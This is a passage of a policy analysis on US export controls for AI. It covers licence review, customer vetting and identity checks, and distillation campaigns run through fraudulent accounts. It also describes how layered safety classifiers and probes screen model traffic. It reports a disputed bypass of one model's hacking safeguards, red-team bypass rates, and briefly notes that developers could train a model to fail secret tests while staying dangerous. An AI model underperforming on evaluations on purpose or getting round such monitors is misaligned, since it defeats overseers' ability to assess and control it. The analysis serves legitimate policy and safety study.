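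Some waits can be much longer than the average. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in July citing reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), 30 per cent of respondents thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, while 47 per cent thought so of other export-control agencies. Companies that want licences have a reason to complain, but that doesn't explain why they rated BIS lower than the other agencies.

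Staffing is probably part of the problem. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that the part of BIS that reviews licences had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Over roughly the same period, annual applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174.

### How often experts agree

The best published evidence of agreement among experts comes from disputes over licences. Of the 37,943 applications that BIS processed in fiscal year 2023, the departments took 614 (1.6 per cent) to the Operating Committee because they disagreed, and took 45 of those to the next level. The experts appear to have agreed on more than 98 per cent of applications.

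That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because BIS denied only 2 per cent of applications that year, and reviewers who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. If two reviewers each objected to 1 per cent of applications chosen at random, they would still agree on about 98 per cent. A department that gives no recommendation within 30 days also counts as having no objection.

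Other practices make disagreement look more common than it is. Reviewing officials told GAO that they sometimes recommended denial just to start a formal dispute, because BIS would then give everyone more information. BIS kept its reports on foreign customers in a separate classified system, and Energy Department officials didn't always know that a report existed.

Agreement did not always settle the matter either. Defense Department officials told GAO that, while looking up past cases, they had found seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions approved by the Operating Committee. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them and said the conditions were redundant or didn't apply to the transaction.

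These disputes also concern whether to approve a sale, which is a different question from which ECCN fits. On exporters' own compliance, one BIS division reviewed a small sample of 79 cases in 2023 and found no violations in 86 per cent of them. BIS does not report how it chose the cases or how many of the violations involved a wrong classification. It also doesn't seem to have published how often two licensing officers choose the same ECCN for the same product, which would be the most relevant figure here.

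Customs officials do comparable work when they give imported goods a tariff code. *ATLAS* (2025) tested language models on 200 US customs rulings, and the best model got all ten digits of the code right for 40 per cent of them. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) has a model work through the tariff rules in fixed stages, and tests this method on *HSCodeComp* (2025), a set of 632 product entries. Few public tests of this kind exist, according to the 2026 paper.

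Such tests measure how often a model matches the official answer, but not how often two officials would agree. The 40 per cent figure also can't be applied to export controls, because every import has a tariff code but many exports fit no control-list entry. A program that always answered "EAR99" might therefore score quite well.

### Language models and ECCNs

In 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on export-control classification in *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*. It gave the model some example products and a tool for looking up federal regulations. The model recognised an Nvidia accelerator board from a photograph, converted units correctly and combined a control-list entry with a definition from another part of the rules. It also classified a chip-making machine correctly even though the researcher had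 mistyped the machine's name.

IAPS calls the results promising but preliminary, and it gives no accuracy rate. Some of the questions also made the answer too easy to find. In one case, the model's output included a remark that the figures in the description matched the thresholds in a particular entry. A real request would come with long data sheets, most of them irrelevant, and would usually concern a product that its manufacturer had already found hard to classify.

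According to IAPS, no errors are acceptable, and checking a model's answer takes as much work as classifying the product from scratch. It concludes that a model is useful for classification only if it is at least as reliable as a human licensing officer. But nobody seems to have published an error rate for licensing officers, so there is nothing to compare a model's error rate with.

IAPS's claim that an AI model saves little work, because an officer must still check its answers, seems too strong. If the model places a chip in ECCN 3A090.a and shows its calculation, the officer can check the arithmetic in minutes. The claim is probably right when the model answers EAR99, because the officer then has to rule out every entry that might apply. IAPS recommends a pilot at BIS to measure the error rate and find the most common mistakes.

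No published study seems to measure how often officials, developers or outside experts reach the same decision when given the same AI models and test results. The best-documented case is a single disagreement, over Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The finding behind the June directive

According to Reddie, the dispute began when a researcher at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that might let attackers use the model for hacking. Amazon's chief executive passed the report on to the administration.

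Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and considered the finding narrow. It said the technique had identified a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It also said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

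Officials considered the danger serious enough to cut off foreign customers from a widely used product. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, possibly within weeks. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a single source cited by Tech Policy Press. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. At least one security researcher who saw the original work considered it defensive research and disputed the word "jailbreak".

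Joseph Hoefer, writing in Tech Policy Press, describes two standards a government could apply to such a finding. Under an incremental-risk standard, the government controls a model only if it materially expands what an adversary could already do with other tools. Under a capability standard, the government controls any model with a sensitive capability, no matter how many other models have it.

The result for Fable 5 depends on the standard and on how far the bypass went.

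| Standard | If the bypass did only what Anthropic saw | If it unlocked most of Mythos 5's hacking skills |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental risk | No control | Control |
| Capability | Probably control | Control |

Much of the argument was therefore about a fact that testers could investigate. Anthropic has the better case on the demonstration it described, because finding known, minor flaws adds little to what attackers can do. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and a demonstration shows only the least a technique can do. Officials might reasonably have worried about what someone else could do with the technique. The head of BIS later testified that the government had made its own evaluation, but the public has no way of knowing whether it found something worse than Anthropic saw.

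Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is good evidence that Commerce singled Anthropic out, but it doesn't show that restricting Fable 5 was pointless. GPT-5.5 is a closed model that runs on OpenAI's servers, so the government could have asked OpenAI to restrict it too. To show that the restriction was pointless, Anthropic would have needed to show that attackers could do the same things with a model they could download.

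Commerce would have trouble defending the directive under the capability standard, though. GPT-5.5 had completed the UK institute's simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no similar letter about it has become public. Anthropic warned that if officials recalled models over every narrow bypass, developers could hardly release new ones. Reddie likewise thinks developers cannot yet build a model that nobody can misuse.

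The government withdrew the directive after 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile, although the timing fits the official's forecast that the lockdown might last a few weeks. But the commerce secretary's final letter relied on promises from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether officials had strengthened their systems, changed their minds about the finding or accepted a bargain.

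### Choosing between the two standards

Incremental risk is the better standard in principle because, as with the release of weights, only the harm a model adds should count. But Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability standard. Nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late.

Another weakness of the incremental standard is that a series of small improvements can pass it. Suppose officials restrict a model only if its success rate on a test attack is at least 10 percentage points higher than that of the best model already available. Developers then release models that succeed 10, 18, 26, 34 and 42 per cent of the time. Each is only 8 points better than the one before, so officials restrict none of them, even though the success rate more than quadruples. Officials could fix this by comparing every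 model with a baseline from a set date, but the baseline would become misleading as open models overtook it.

The incremental standard also requires much more knowledge, because officials need to know what every other leading model can do, including Chinese ones, and what attackers already have. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have this expertise. He expects them to drift towards the capability standard because it is easier to administer, whether or not it is the right one. CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models show that the government can do some of this work, but it has not published a rule for which results lead to which restrictions.

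### Secret and published criteria

If developers knew the exact tasks in the government's classified hacking benchmark, they could train a model to fail them, or to refuse them while remaining dangerous on others. Publishing the tasks could also reveal which weaknesses in American systems worry officials most, or what intelligence agencies have learned about a foreign group's methods.

These are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide the pass mark or the kinds of ability that count. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the dangerous abilities they test for. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether to allow a month for review before launch. A judge can read secret evidence in private, but still needs a standard to compare it with. Secrecy also makes it difficult to show that officials treated a disfavoured company worse than its rivals. Transformer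 raises this concern about the June directive, given the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise in which officials would publish what triggers an AI review but keep the tests secret. The proposal is based on encryption and chip controls, for which the government published the thresholds and kept its assessment methods classified.

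The published trigger might be the ability to take over a simulated corporate network, without human help, in at least 2 of 10 attempts. The design of the government's network would stay classified, but Osprey's developer could build its own network and run the test. If Osprey succeeded 4 times in 10, the developer would know to expect a review. If Osprey never succeeded, it could still meet the trigger on the government's network, because a model's performance can vary between networks. Even so, the developer would know what officials were looking for and could dispute a result that didn't meet the published trigger.

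This seems clearly better than keeping both secret. The government would reveal little, since a foreign agency would learn only that the United States worries about automated hacking. A developer might stop improving a model just below the threshold, but making developers cautious about hacking skills is part of the control's purpose.

De Mooy would also require the agency to choose from a fixed set of outcomes, from approval to restriction under a named law, and to give written reasons with secret details removed. If the review period ran out, the developer could release the model. This would put pressure on a slow agency, but an understaffed one could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. The mistake would be permanent for open weights, so a short extension with stated reasons would be safer.

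She also wants appeals to go to a different authority, and says companies already have this right under export controls. But under BIS's published rules, a company must appeal within 45 days to the under secretary who runs the bureau, so the appeal stays within BIS.

De Mooy reports that the administration told CAISI, days after the executive order of June 2026, to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so any such instruction can't have covered all of them.

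### Who should judge

A developer, a government agency and an outside assessor have different strengths as judges.

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and its training best | Profits from a release | Can test during training |
| Government agency | Has intelligence about attackers | Doesn't sell the model, but may have political motives | Up to 30 days under the US framework |
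| Federally funded research centre | Has technical staff and secure facilities | Takes no money from developers, but depends on the government | Adds a step to the agency's review |
| Auditor hired by the developer | Depends on what the developer shows it | The developer pays it | Can work alongside the developer |

Reddie worries that companies are becoming gatekeepers for strategically important technologies. They may know more than the government, but they have to compete with one another while enforcing vague public aims. Developers should still make the first assessment, because nobody else can do it as early, but their commercial interest is a strong reason not to give them the final decision.

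Giving the decision to an agency creates a different problem. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first and that cleared officials make the final decision. Contracts limit these centres' outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

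The federation accepts that this would take more time and money, but considers it manageable because the centres already have government contracts and technical staff. The centres would probably be good at catching technical errors, but they might be less willing to contradict the Defense Department, which funds many of them and would choose the assessors under the proposal.

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are to hire their own auditors by the end of December. According to CNA (2026), they also agreed to set up internal safety teams and to announce, by the same date, how they would introduce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An independent committee of each company's board should aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

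The minimum standards for those controls are also due on 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, so an auditor who started on time might have no agreed standards to audit against for the first few weeks. The companies' commitments also don't give the auditor power to delay a release. An auditor could usefully find that a company had ignored its own rules, but the company or the government would still decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

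## How fast and how reliably customers can be checked

An agency may take weeks to decide whether a model is dangerous, but an API provider has only minutes to decide whether it may serve a new customer, because people expect to use an account within minutes of opening it. For a full customer check, the provider must answer seven questions, which need different kinds of evidence. The times in the table are rough guesses for an ordinary case.

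| Question | Usual evidence | Time | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | Photo ID and a selfie | Minutes | A real person passes, then hands over the account |
| Where are they? | Internet address, phone number, billing address | Under a second | The user connects through a machine in another country |
| What is their nationality? | Passport, proof of permanent residence | Minutes to days | The document doesn't settle it, or the customer is a firm with many users |
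| Who owns the firm? | Company registers, shareholder lists | Minutes to weeks | Ownership runs through places with secret registers |
| Is anyone barred? | Government lists | Seconds, plus minutes for each possible match | The name has another spelling, or the firm has a new one |
| What do they want it for? | Application form, contracts, references | Hours to days | The customer lies, or changes plans |
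| Will they pass it on? | Contract terms, patterns of use | Weeks | A reseller mixes hidden users with honest ones |

Few providers ask every customer all seven questions. Osprey's developer might check only location and the barred-party lists for an ordinary account, but ask all seven questions of the bank in Singapore that wants a copy of the weights.

### Identity documents

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users of Claude for a government-issued photo ID and a selfie. An outside company, Persona, compares the two and checks that the selfie shows a live person. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, the requirement applied to a "small number of cases", such as when users wanted certain capabilities or their accounts came up in routine checks. Most users had therefore probably not shown Anthropic any identity document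 when the Commerce Department's directive arrived in June.

Anthropic rejects photocopies, scans, driving licences stored on a phone, student cards and temporary paper IDs, according to its *Identity verification*. This makes forgery harder, but it also excludes honest people whose only current ID is a temporary paper one.

A successful match shows that the person in the photo took the selfie, but not who will use the account later, so a criminal can pay somebody with a clean record to open it.

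### Location and nationality

A provider can estimate a user's location immediately from the internet address each request comes from, because most addresses belong to networks in a known country. The estimate is good enough to keep casual users in a blocked country off a service, but a determined user can get around the block by connecting through a machine in an allowed country.

An internet address does not show a user's citizenship. From the address alone, a provider cannot tell a French engineer in California from her American neighbour, or an American on holiday in Paris from a Parisian. The June directive was about nationality, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign addresses. If 10 million people used a service from US addresses and 5 per cent of them were foreign persons, even a perfect location block would leave 500,000 people covered by the order with access.

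Identity documents would have helped only partly. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that a driving licence would also be accepted, but foreign residents can get an ordinary US driving licence. A passport alone would not always have been enough either, because the commerce secretary's letter referred to a "foreign person", a term that in US export rules normally excludes permanent residents. An engineer with an Indian passport and a US green card would have needed to show both.

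Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes Anthropic as "unable to screen its users by nationality". Anthropic gave no technical explanation that evening, writing only that it had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests don't come from a person logging in, because companies build models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents. This is probably the hardest part of the problem. If an American manufacturer with 5,000 employees has one API account, its requests carry the company's credentials and don't identify the employee behind each one.

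To keep the models running for Americans, Anthropic would have needed several things it apparently lacked:

- proof of citizenship or exempt status from each individual user;
- a reliable commitment from each business customer that only eligible employees and contractors could reach the models, including through automated tools;
- the same commitment from every company that resold the models or routed requests to them;
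- a way for its servers to tell eligible requests from the rest.

Checking staff at its own American offices would have been the easy part, since US employers already record whether new hires are citizens, permanent residents or foreigners with permission to work.

Collecting documents from everyone would have been slow. If 100 million users sent documents and a person had to spend ten minutes on 1 per cent of cases, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, a year's work for more than 80 people. Anthropic could have restored access gradually as people passed, but business customers would still have had to check their own staff.

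The second letter, two weeks later, let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, so nobody had to establish each employee's nationality. Checking an organisation is much easier than checking every person who works there, and the change suggests that nationality was a poor criterion for API access.

### Who owns a company

Checking where a company is registered doesn't reveal who controls it. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reports that companies from restricted regions kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred companies controlled from those regions, wherever they operate. The rule covers firms more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia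 Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

"Indirectly" is hard to apply. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company 36 per cent of the software firm, which is under the limit. But the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the software firm, so in practice it can decide what the software firm does. Anthropic says its concern is control, which favours covering the firm.

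A percentage test can also miss an investor who controls a company without owning a majority of it. A company would pass even if a Chinese investor held 45 per cent of its shares and had the right to appoint most of its board.

How long it takes to identify a customer's owners depends mostly on the company registers available. A reviewer can look up a British company's declared controllers in a few minutes, but tracing a chain of private companies through several jurisdictions that keep ownership secret may take weeks and still end with a nominee instead of the real owner. Owners can also sell their shares the day after the check, so a provider that checks only once will gradually lose track of who owns its customers.

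The rule also harms honest customers. A Singaporean accounting firm whose owners are in Shanghai loses access even if nobody there has ever shared anything with the Chinese government. Anthropic responds that Chinese law can compel such a firm to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of its past conduct.

### Names on a list

Screening against barred-party lists seems like the simplest check, because software can compare a name with every entry in seconds. It is harder when the controls also cover companies that aren't on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) expanded its end-user controls to cover affiliates of certain listed entities, then suspended the expansion for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. When the expansion is in force, providers also have to trace who owns a customer, because a name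 search can miss an unlisted affiliate.

Even plain name matching produces many false alarms. Chinese, Arabic and Russian names can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet, so the software has to accept near matches. Thousands of people may also share a name with one barred person. Banks have screened names for decades and commonly find that most of their alerts are false. The AI developers don't seem to have published how many of their alerts are false, how long reviewers spend on each alert or how many barred customers get through.

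Suppose Osprey's developer gets a million new accounts, its software flags 2 per cent of them, and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each. That makes 20,000 alerts and about 3,300 hours of review. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on alerts, 28 people can clear them in a month of 20 working days. If all the accounts arrive in the week after a launch, the developer would need about 111 people to clear the alerts that week. With only 28, some flagged customers would wait nearly a month for their review.

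The total depends heavily on how many alerts are hard to resolve. If 5 per cent of them need two hours of research into ownership instead of ten minutes, the total rises to about 5,200 hours.

Now suppose 50 of the million applicants are barred, and the software flags 45 of them. Only one alert in 444 is genuine. A reviewer who handles 36 alerts a day sees a genuine one about every 12 working days and, after dismissing hundreds of false ones, may well dismiss it too. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a tenth of the genuine alerts, 9 or 10 of the 50 barred applicants get accounts, including the 5 the software missed.

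Asking for a date of birth would settle many of these alerts automatically. If it settled 80 per cent of them, the original 3,300 hours would fall to fewer than 700. But the developer would have to collect a million dates of birth, nearly all from people who resemble no one on any list.

Missed matches are the hardest errors to measure because they produce no alert. A provider can estimate how many occur by submitting invented applicants whose details match real list entries, with some names misspelled, and counting how many get through. A regulator could ask every developer to run the same test and publish the results.

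### Stated use and resale

A customer's stated purpose is the weakest evidence in the check, because the customer writes it. A reviewer can still see whether it fits the other facts. A request for help with fraud detection is more plausible from a bank than from a two-week-old company with no website. Trusted-access programmes ask for references and accreditation for this reason. After these checks, the provider mostly has to rely on how the customer behaves.

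The best evidence on resale comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of the access came through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

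| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match, so a reviewer looking at one account might have noticed nothing. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. It saw shared payment methods, coordinated timing and the same kinds of request repeated on a huge scale. It then traced the campaigns to particular companies using internet addresses and other technical records. Industry partners had seen some of the same actors.

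This evidence suggests that later monitoring worked better than the checks at sign-up, which let in 24,000 accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign, which ran to 13 million exchanges, had already obtained a great deal. The evidence also comes from Anthropic itself, which doesn't say how many legitimate accounts it closed by mistake and can't count the campaigns it missed.

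OpenAI had a similar problem. It told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports.

Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. It also shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. Stricter identity checks would make this fraud more expensive because each replacement account would need another person's documents. A well-funded company might still pay, while an honest student who can't get a discounted account has fewer options.

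### What chip exporters must ask

The November 2026 chip rule requires exporters to check their customers' customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In January, BIS rules for some chip exports had already called for recipients to check their customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had predicted that any limits on remote access would require more such checks.

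The rule's 12 million TPP limit applies only if the exporter knows whom the data centre serves, so an exporter might prefer not to ask. But "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, and the rule is written to discourage exporters from avoiding the question.

An American company that wants to sell servers to a data centre in Norway must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. It must also keep the answers in case BIS asks for them. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the lack of an answer "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", in the words of the rule quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The exporter must then resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

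The presumption gives both companies a reason to keep good records, but it can also count against a data centre operator that has done nothing wrong. The Norwegian company may have promised its customers confidentiality. It could perhaps describe its screening and report how much computing it sells to Chinese-owned firms without naming them. BIS would decide whether that is "sufficient information".

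Exporters have to measure the computing power they rent out fairly exactly. National Law Review calculates that four of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 chips, come to about 10.4 million TPP, while five exceed the limit. A data centre that rents four racks to a Shenzhen company can therefore cross the limit by adding one more. The exporter must warn the buyer that a later change of this kind needs a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

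BIS also reads a 2023 control as covering chips exported to a data centre, even one below 12 million TPP, if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of its computing. If the Norwegian centre has 400 H100s, or about 6.3 million TPP, and rents 60 per cent of them to the Shenzhen company, it is well under the new threshold, but the 2023 control still applies. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that this was always the rule and advises violators to report themselves. Exporters may therefore have to work out who was using chips they sold three years ago.

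There is also an exemption for computing provided exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if someone files a report online. A Chinese shopping site could qualify, but the exemption depends on stated use, and the exporter would have trouble confirming from outside that the same chips were never used to train anything else.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They have to identify their customers' owners and apply early enough for BIS to review the application before that deadline.

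BIS could write a similar presumption for resellers of API access, if it had the legal power to control that access. A reseller that refused to identify its users would lose its own access. The rule would probably have made large hidden networks harder to run, though a reseller willing to open 20,000 fraudulent accounts would also be willing to invent a customer list.

### Technology control plans for foreign staff

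A laboratory knows far more about its employees than about its customers, and it can spend much longer checking an employee than a customer. Defence contractors, chip companies and universities have long managed foreign employees' access to sensitive work through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what. BIS looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

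Just Security recommends that AI laboratories adapt these plans by logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. A conventional company can record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Logging matters most for unreleased models, which usually have fewer restrictions than public ones, and for tests that try to elicit help with weapons.

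The article would match the depth of vetting to the harm an employee could do.

| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and barred-party lists |
| Unreleased models, weapons or hacking tests | Travel, business and personal ties to countries of concern |
| Ability to move weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, finances and foreign influence, with continuing checks |

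No provider could check its customers as closely as a laboratory can check its staff. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 technical staff and spends half an hour checking each of the 900 who do ordinary work, ten hours on each of the 80 in the middle group and 60 hours on each of the 20 with the most sensitive access. The total is 2,450 hours, or almost two and a half hours per employee. In the earlier example, Osprey's developer spent 3,300 hours reviewing a million new accounts, or about 12 seconds per account.

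US arms-export rules treat regular travel to certain countries, or continuing contact with their agents, as a warning sign, but don't bar people from technical data because of nationality alone. Just Security argues that laboratories should also look at conduct. This seems right, because an American with large debts and access to the weights may be a greater danger than a Chinese citizen who designs the website.

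Even with a plan, the laboratory needs a licence for any employee whose job involves controlled technology, unless an exception applies. It has to apply for each employee individually, with a résumé, and keep the person away from the controlled work in the meantime. Chinese nationals are the hardest cases because the exceptions for partner countries don't cover them and the policy under the arms-export rules is to deny their applications. Just Security proposes keeping such employees out of some weapons tests but not away from the models altogether.

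Privacy law complicates the deeper checks. In California, an employer that hires an outside investigator has to tell the employee what the enquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. These rules protect employees against false accusations, but they also let a real spy see what the investigator found. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs security agencies to offer laboratories help with vetting. The agencies could keep the intelligence and give the laboratory only a recommendation, but employees would then find it much harder to challenge mistakes.

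### Privacy and exclusion

TechRadar reports that some users worried about where their passports would end up when Anthropic announced its identity check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a separate company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic limits how long Persona keeps them. These precautions are sensible, but users still have to trust two companies instead of one, and if their selfies are stolen, they can't change their faces as they would a password.

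The case for requiring documents depends heavily on who is applying. Suppose a document check turns away 3 per cent of honest people, because they lack the right papers or won't hand them over, and stops half of the people it is meant to stop. Among a million ordinary users, 50 of whom should be refused, it excludes about 30,000 honest people and stops 25 of the 50, or 1,200 honest people excluded for each person stopped. Among 1,000 applicants for Osprey's unblocked hacking version, 10 of them criminals, it excludes about 30 honest people and stops 5 criminals, or six honest people excluded for each criminal stopped.

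Checking ordinary users also prevents little, because they get a model that refuses dangerous requests and could often download something comparable within a year. An applicant for the unblocked version would get capabilities that the developer withholds from everyone else, so demanding documents seems justified, and more so for a copy of the weights. Location, payment details and list screening are probably enough for ordinary accounts, with documents required only if an account raises suspicion.

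Developers could also collect less information from customers. To apply a nationality rule, a developer needs only a yes or no, which a bank or government office that has already seen the customer's documents could provide without sharing them. Anthropic could then have restored access for individual Americans much faster in June, though it still would not have known who was using the manufacturer's single API account.

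## How fast and how reliably requests can be checked

A provider that knows who owns an account still has to check what it is used for. Customer checks can take weeks, but people expect an answer to start within seconds, so software has to do nearly all the checking of requests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described much the same approach, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models.

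### Before and after the answer

The check starts with a classifier, a small AI model trained to label text as allowed or prohibited. It scores the prompt before the main model replies. If the score is above a threshold, the provider can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt, in small batches as the model writes. It needs both because a paragraph of chemistry can look harmless without the question. If the score gets too high, the system blocks the rest of the answer, though the user may already have read the beginning.

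Running a good classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so developers run a lighter one first and send only the suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, in which a first step that took little compute eliminated most of the candidates. OpenAI's first stage sorts conversations by topic, for example by detecting whether they concern biology, while Anthropic's detects attempts to get around the safeguards.

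Anthropic's first stage is a probe. As a language model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

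If the probe's score is high enough, the stronger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

| Stage | What it reads | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier or probe | Every exchange | Before and during the answer |
| Stronger classifier | Exchanges that the cheap stage flags | During the answer at Anthropic, sometimes afterwards at OpenAI |
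| Pattern analysis | Stored requests from many sessions and accounts | After the answer, for as long as the provider keeps the data |
| Human review | Cases that the software flags | After the answer |

*Exstill* explains that OpenAI sometimes runs its stronger model separately so that users don't have to wait for it. The model's verdict may then come after the user has read the answer.

### What developers have measured

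Anthropic published its first system of this kind in 2025. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype resisted attacks but refused too many harmless questions. Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 artificial attack prompts. According to *Exstill*, 86 per cent of them succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95 per cent of the attacks that would have worked. They also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic estimated the extra computing from a random sample of 1,000 real exchanges, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

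The newer two-stage system needs much less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the stronger classifier, and together they flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic for refusal. That figure includes any harmful requests they caught, so they wrongly flagged at most 0.05 per cent of traffic.

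The new system used 3.5 per cent as much computing as the old system. If the old one added about 24 per cent to the cost of running a model, the new one should add about 0.8 per cent, close to Anthropic's estimate of about 1 per cent. None of the three companies seems to have published the added delay in seconds.

In the paper's side-by-side comparison, the new design cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.05 per cent of production traffic. This is a smaller improvement than the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent suggests. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.036 and 0.038 per cent, but cost far more to run.

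With enough skill and effort, people can bypass any of these safeguards, so developers pay outsiders to try. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. A weakness counted as serious if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The rate per attempt fell by almost three-quarters, but a single discovery is weak evidence that the new system is better. If it were no better than the old one, testers would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one weakness or none.

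| System | Test set | Result | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifiers, 2025 | 10,000 artificial attacks | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Anthropic |
| First classifiers, 2025 | Claude.ai traffic | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | Anthropic |
| Two-stage system, 2026 | A month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% flagged for refusal | Anthropic |
| Two-stage system, 2026 | 198,000 attempts to bypass it | One serious weakness | Outside testers in Anthropic's programme |
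| Fable 5 at launch | Early user sessions | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 at launch | Single harmful requests about hacking | Complied with none | An outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name |

Outsiders have tested resistance to attack much more than they have checked false alarms. UK AISI, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI all tested versions of the two-stage system, though the paper does not report their results separately. UK AISI also tested Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief first session. The machine-learning conference ICLR published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but reviewers would not normally have had access to the customer traffic behind the 0.05 per cent figure.

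An outsider can measure false alarms only by sending harmless requests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used academic multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the rates apply only to the time of testing. Exam questions are also a poor sample of what customers ask.

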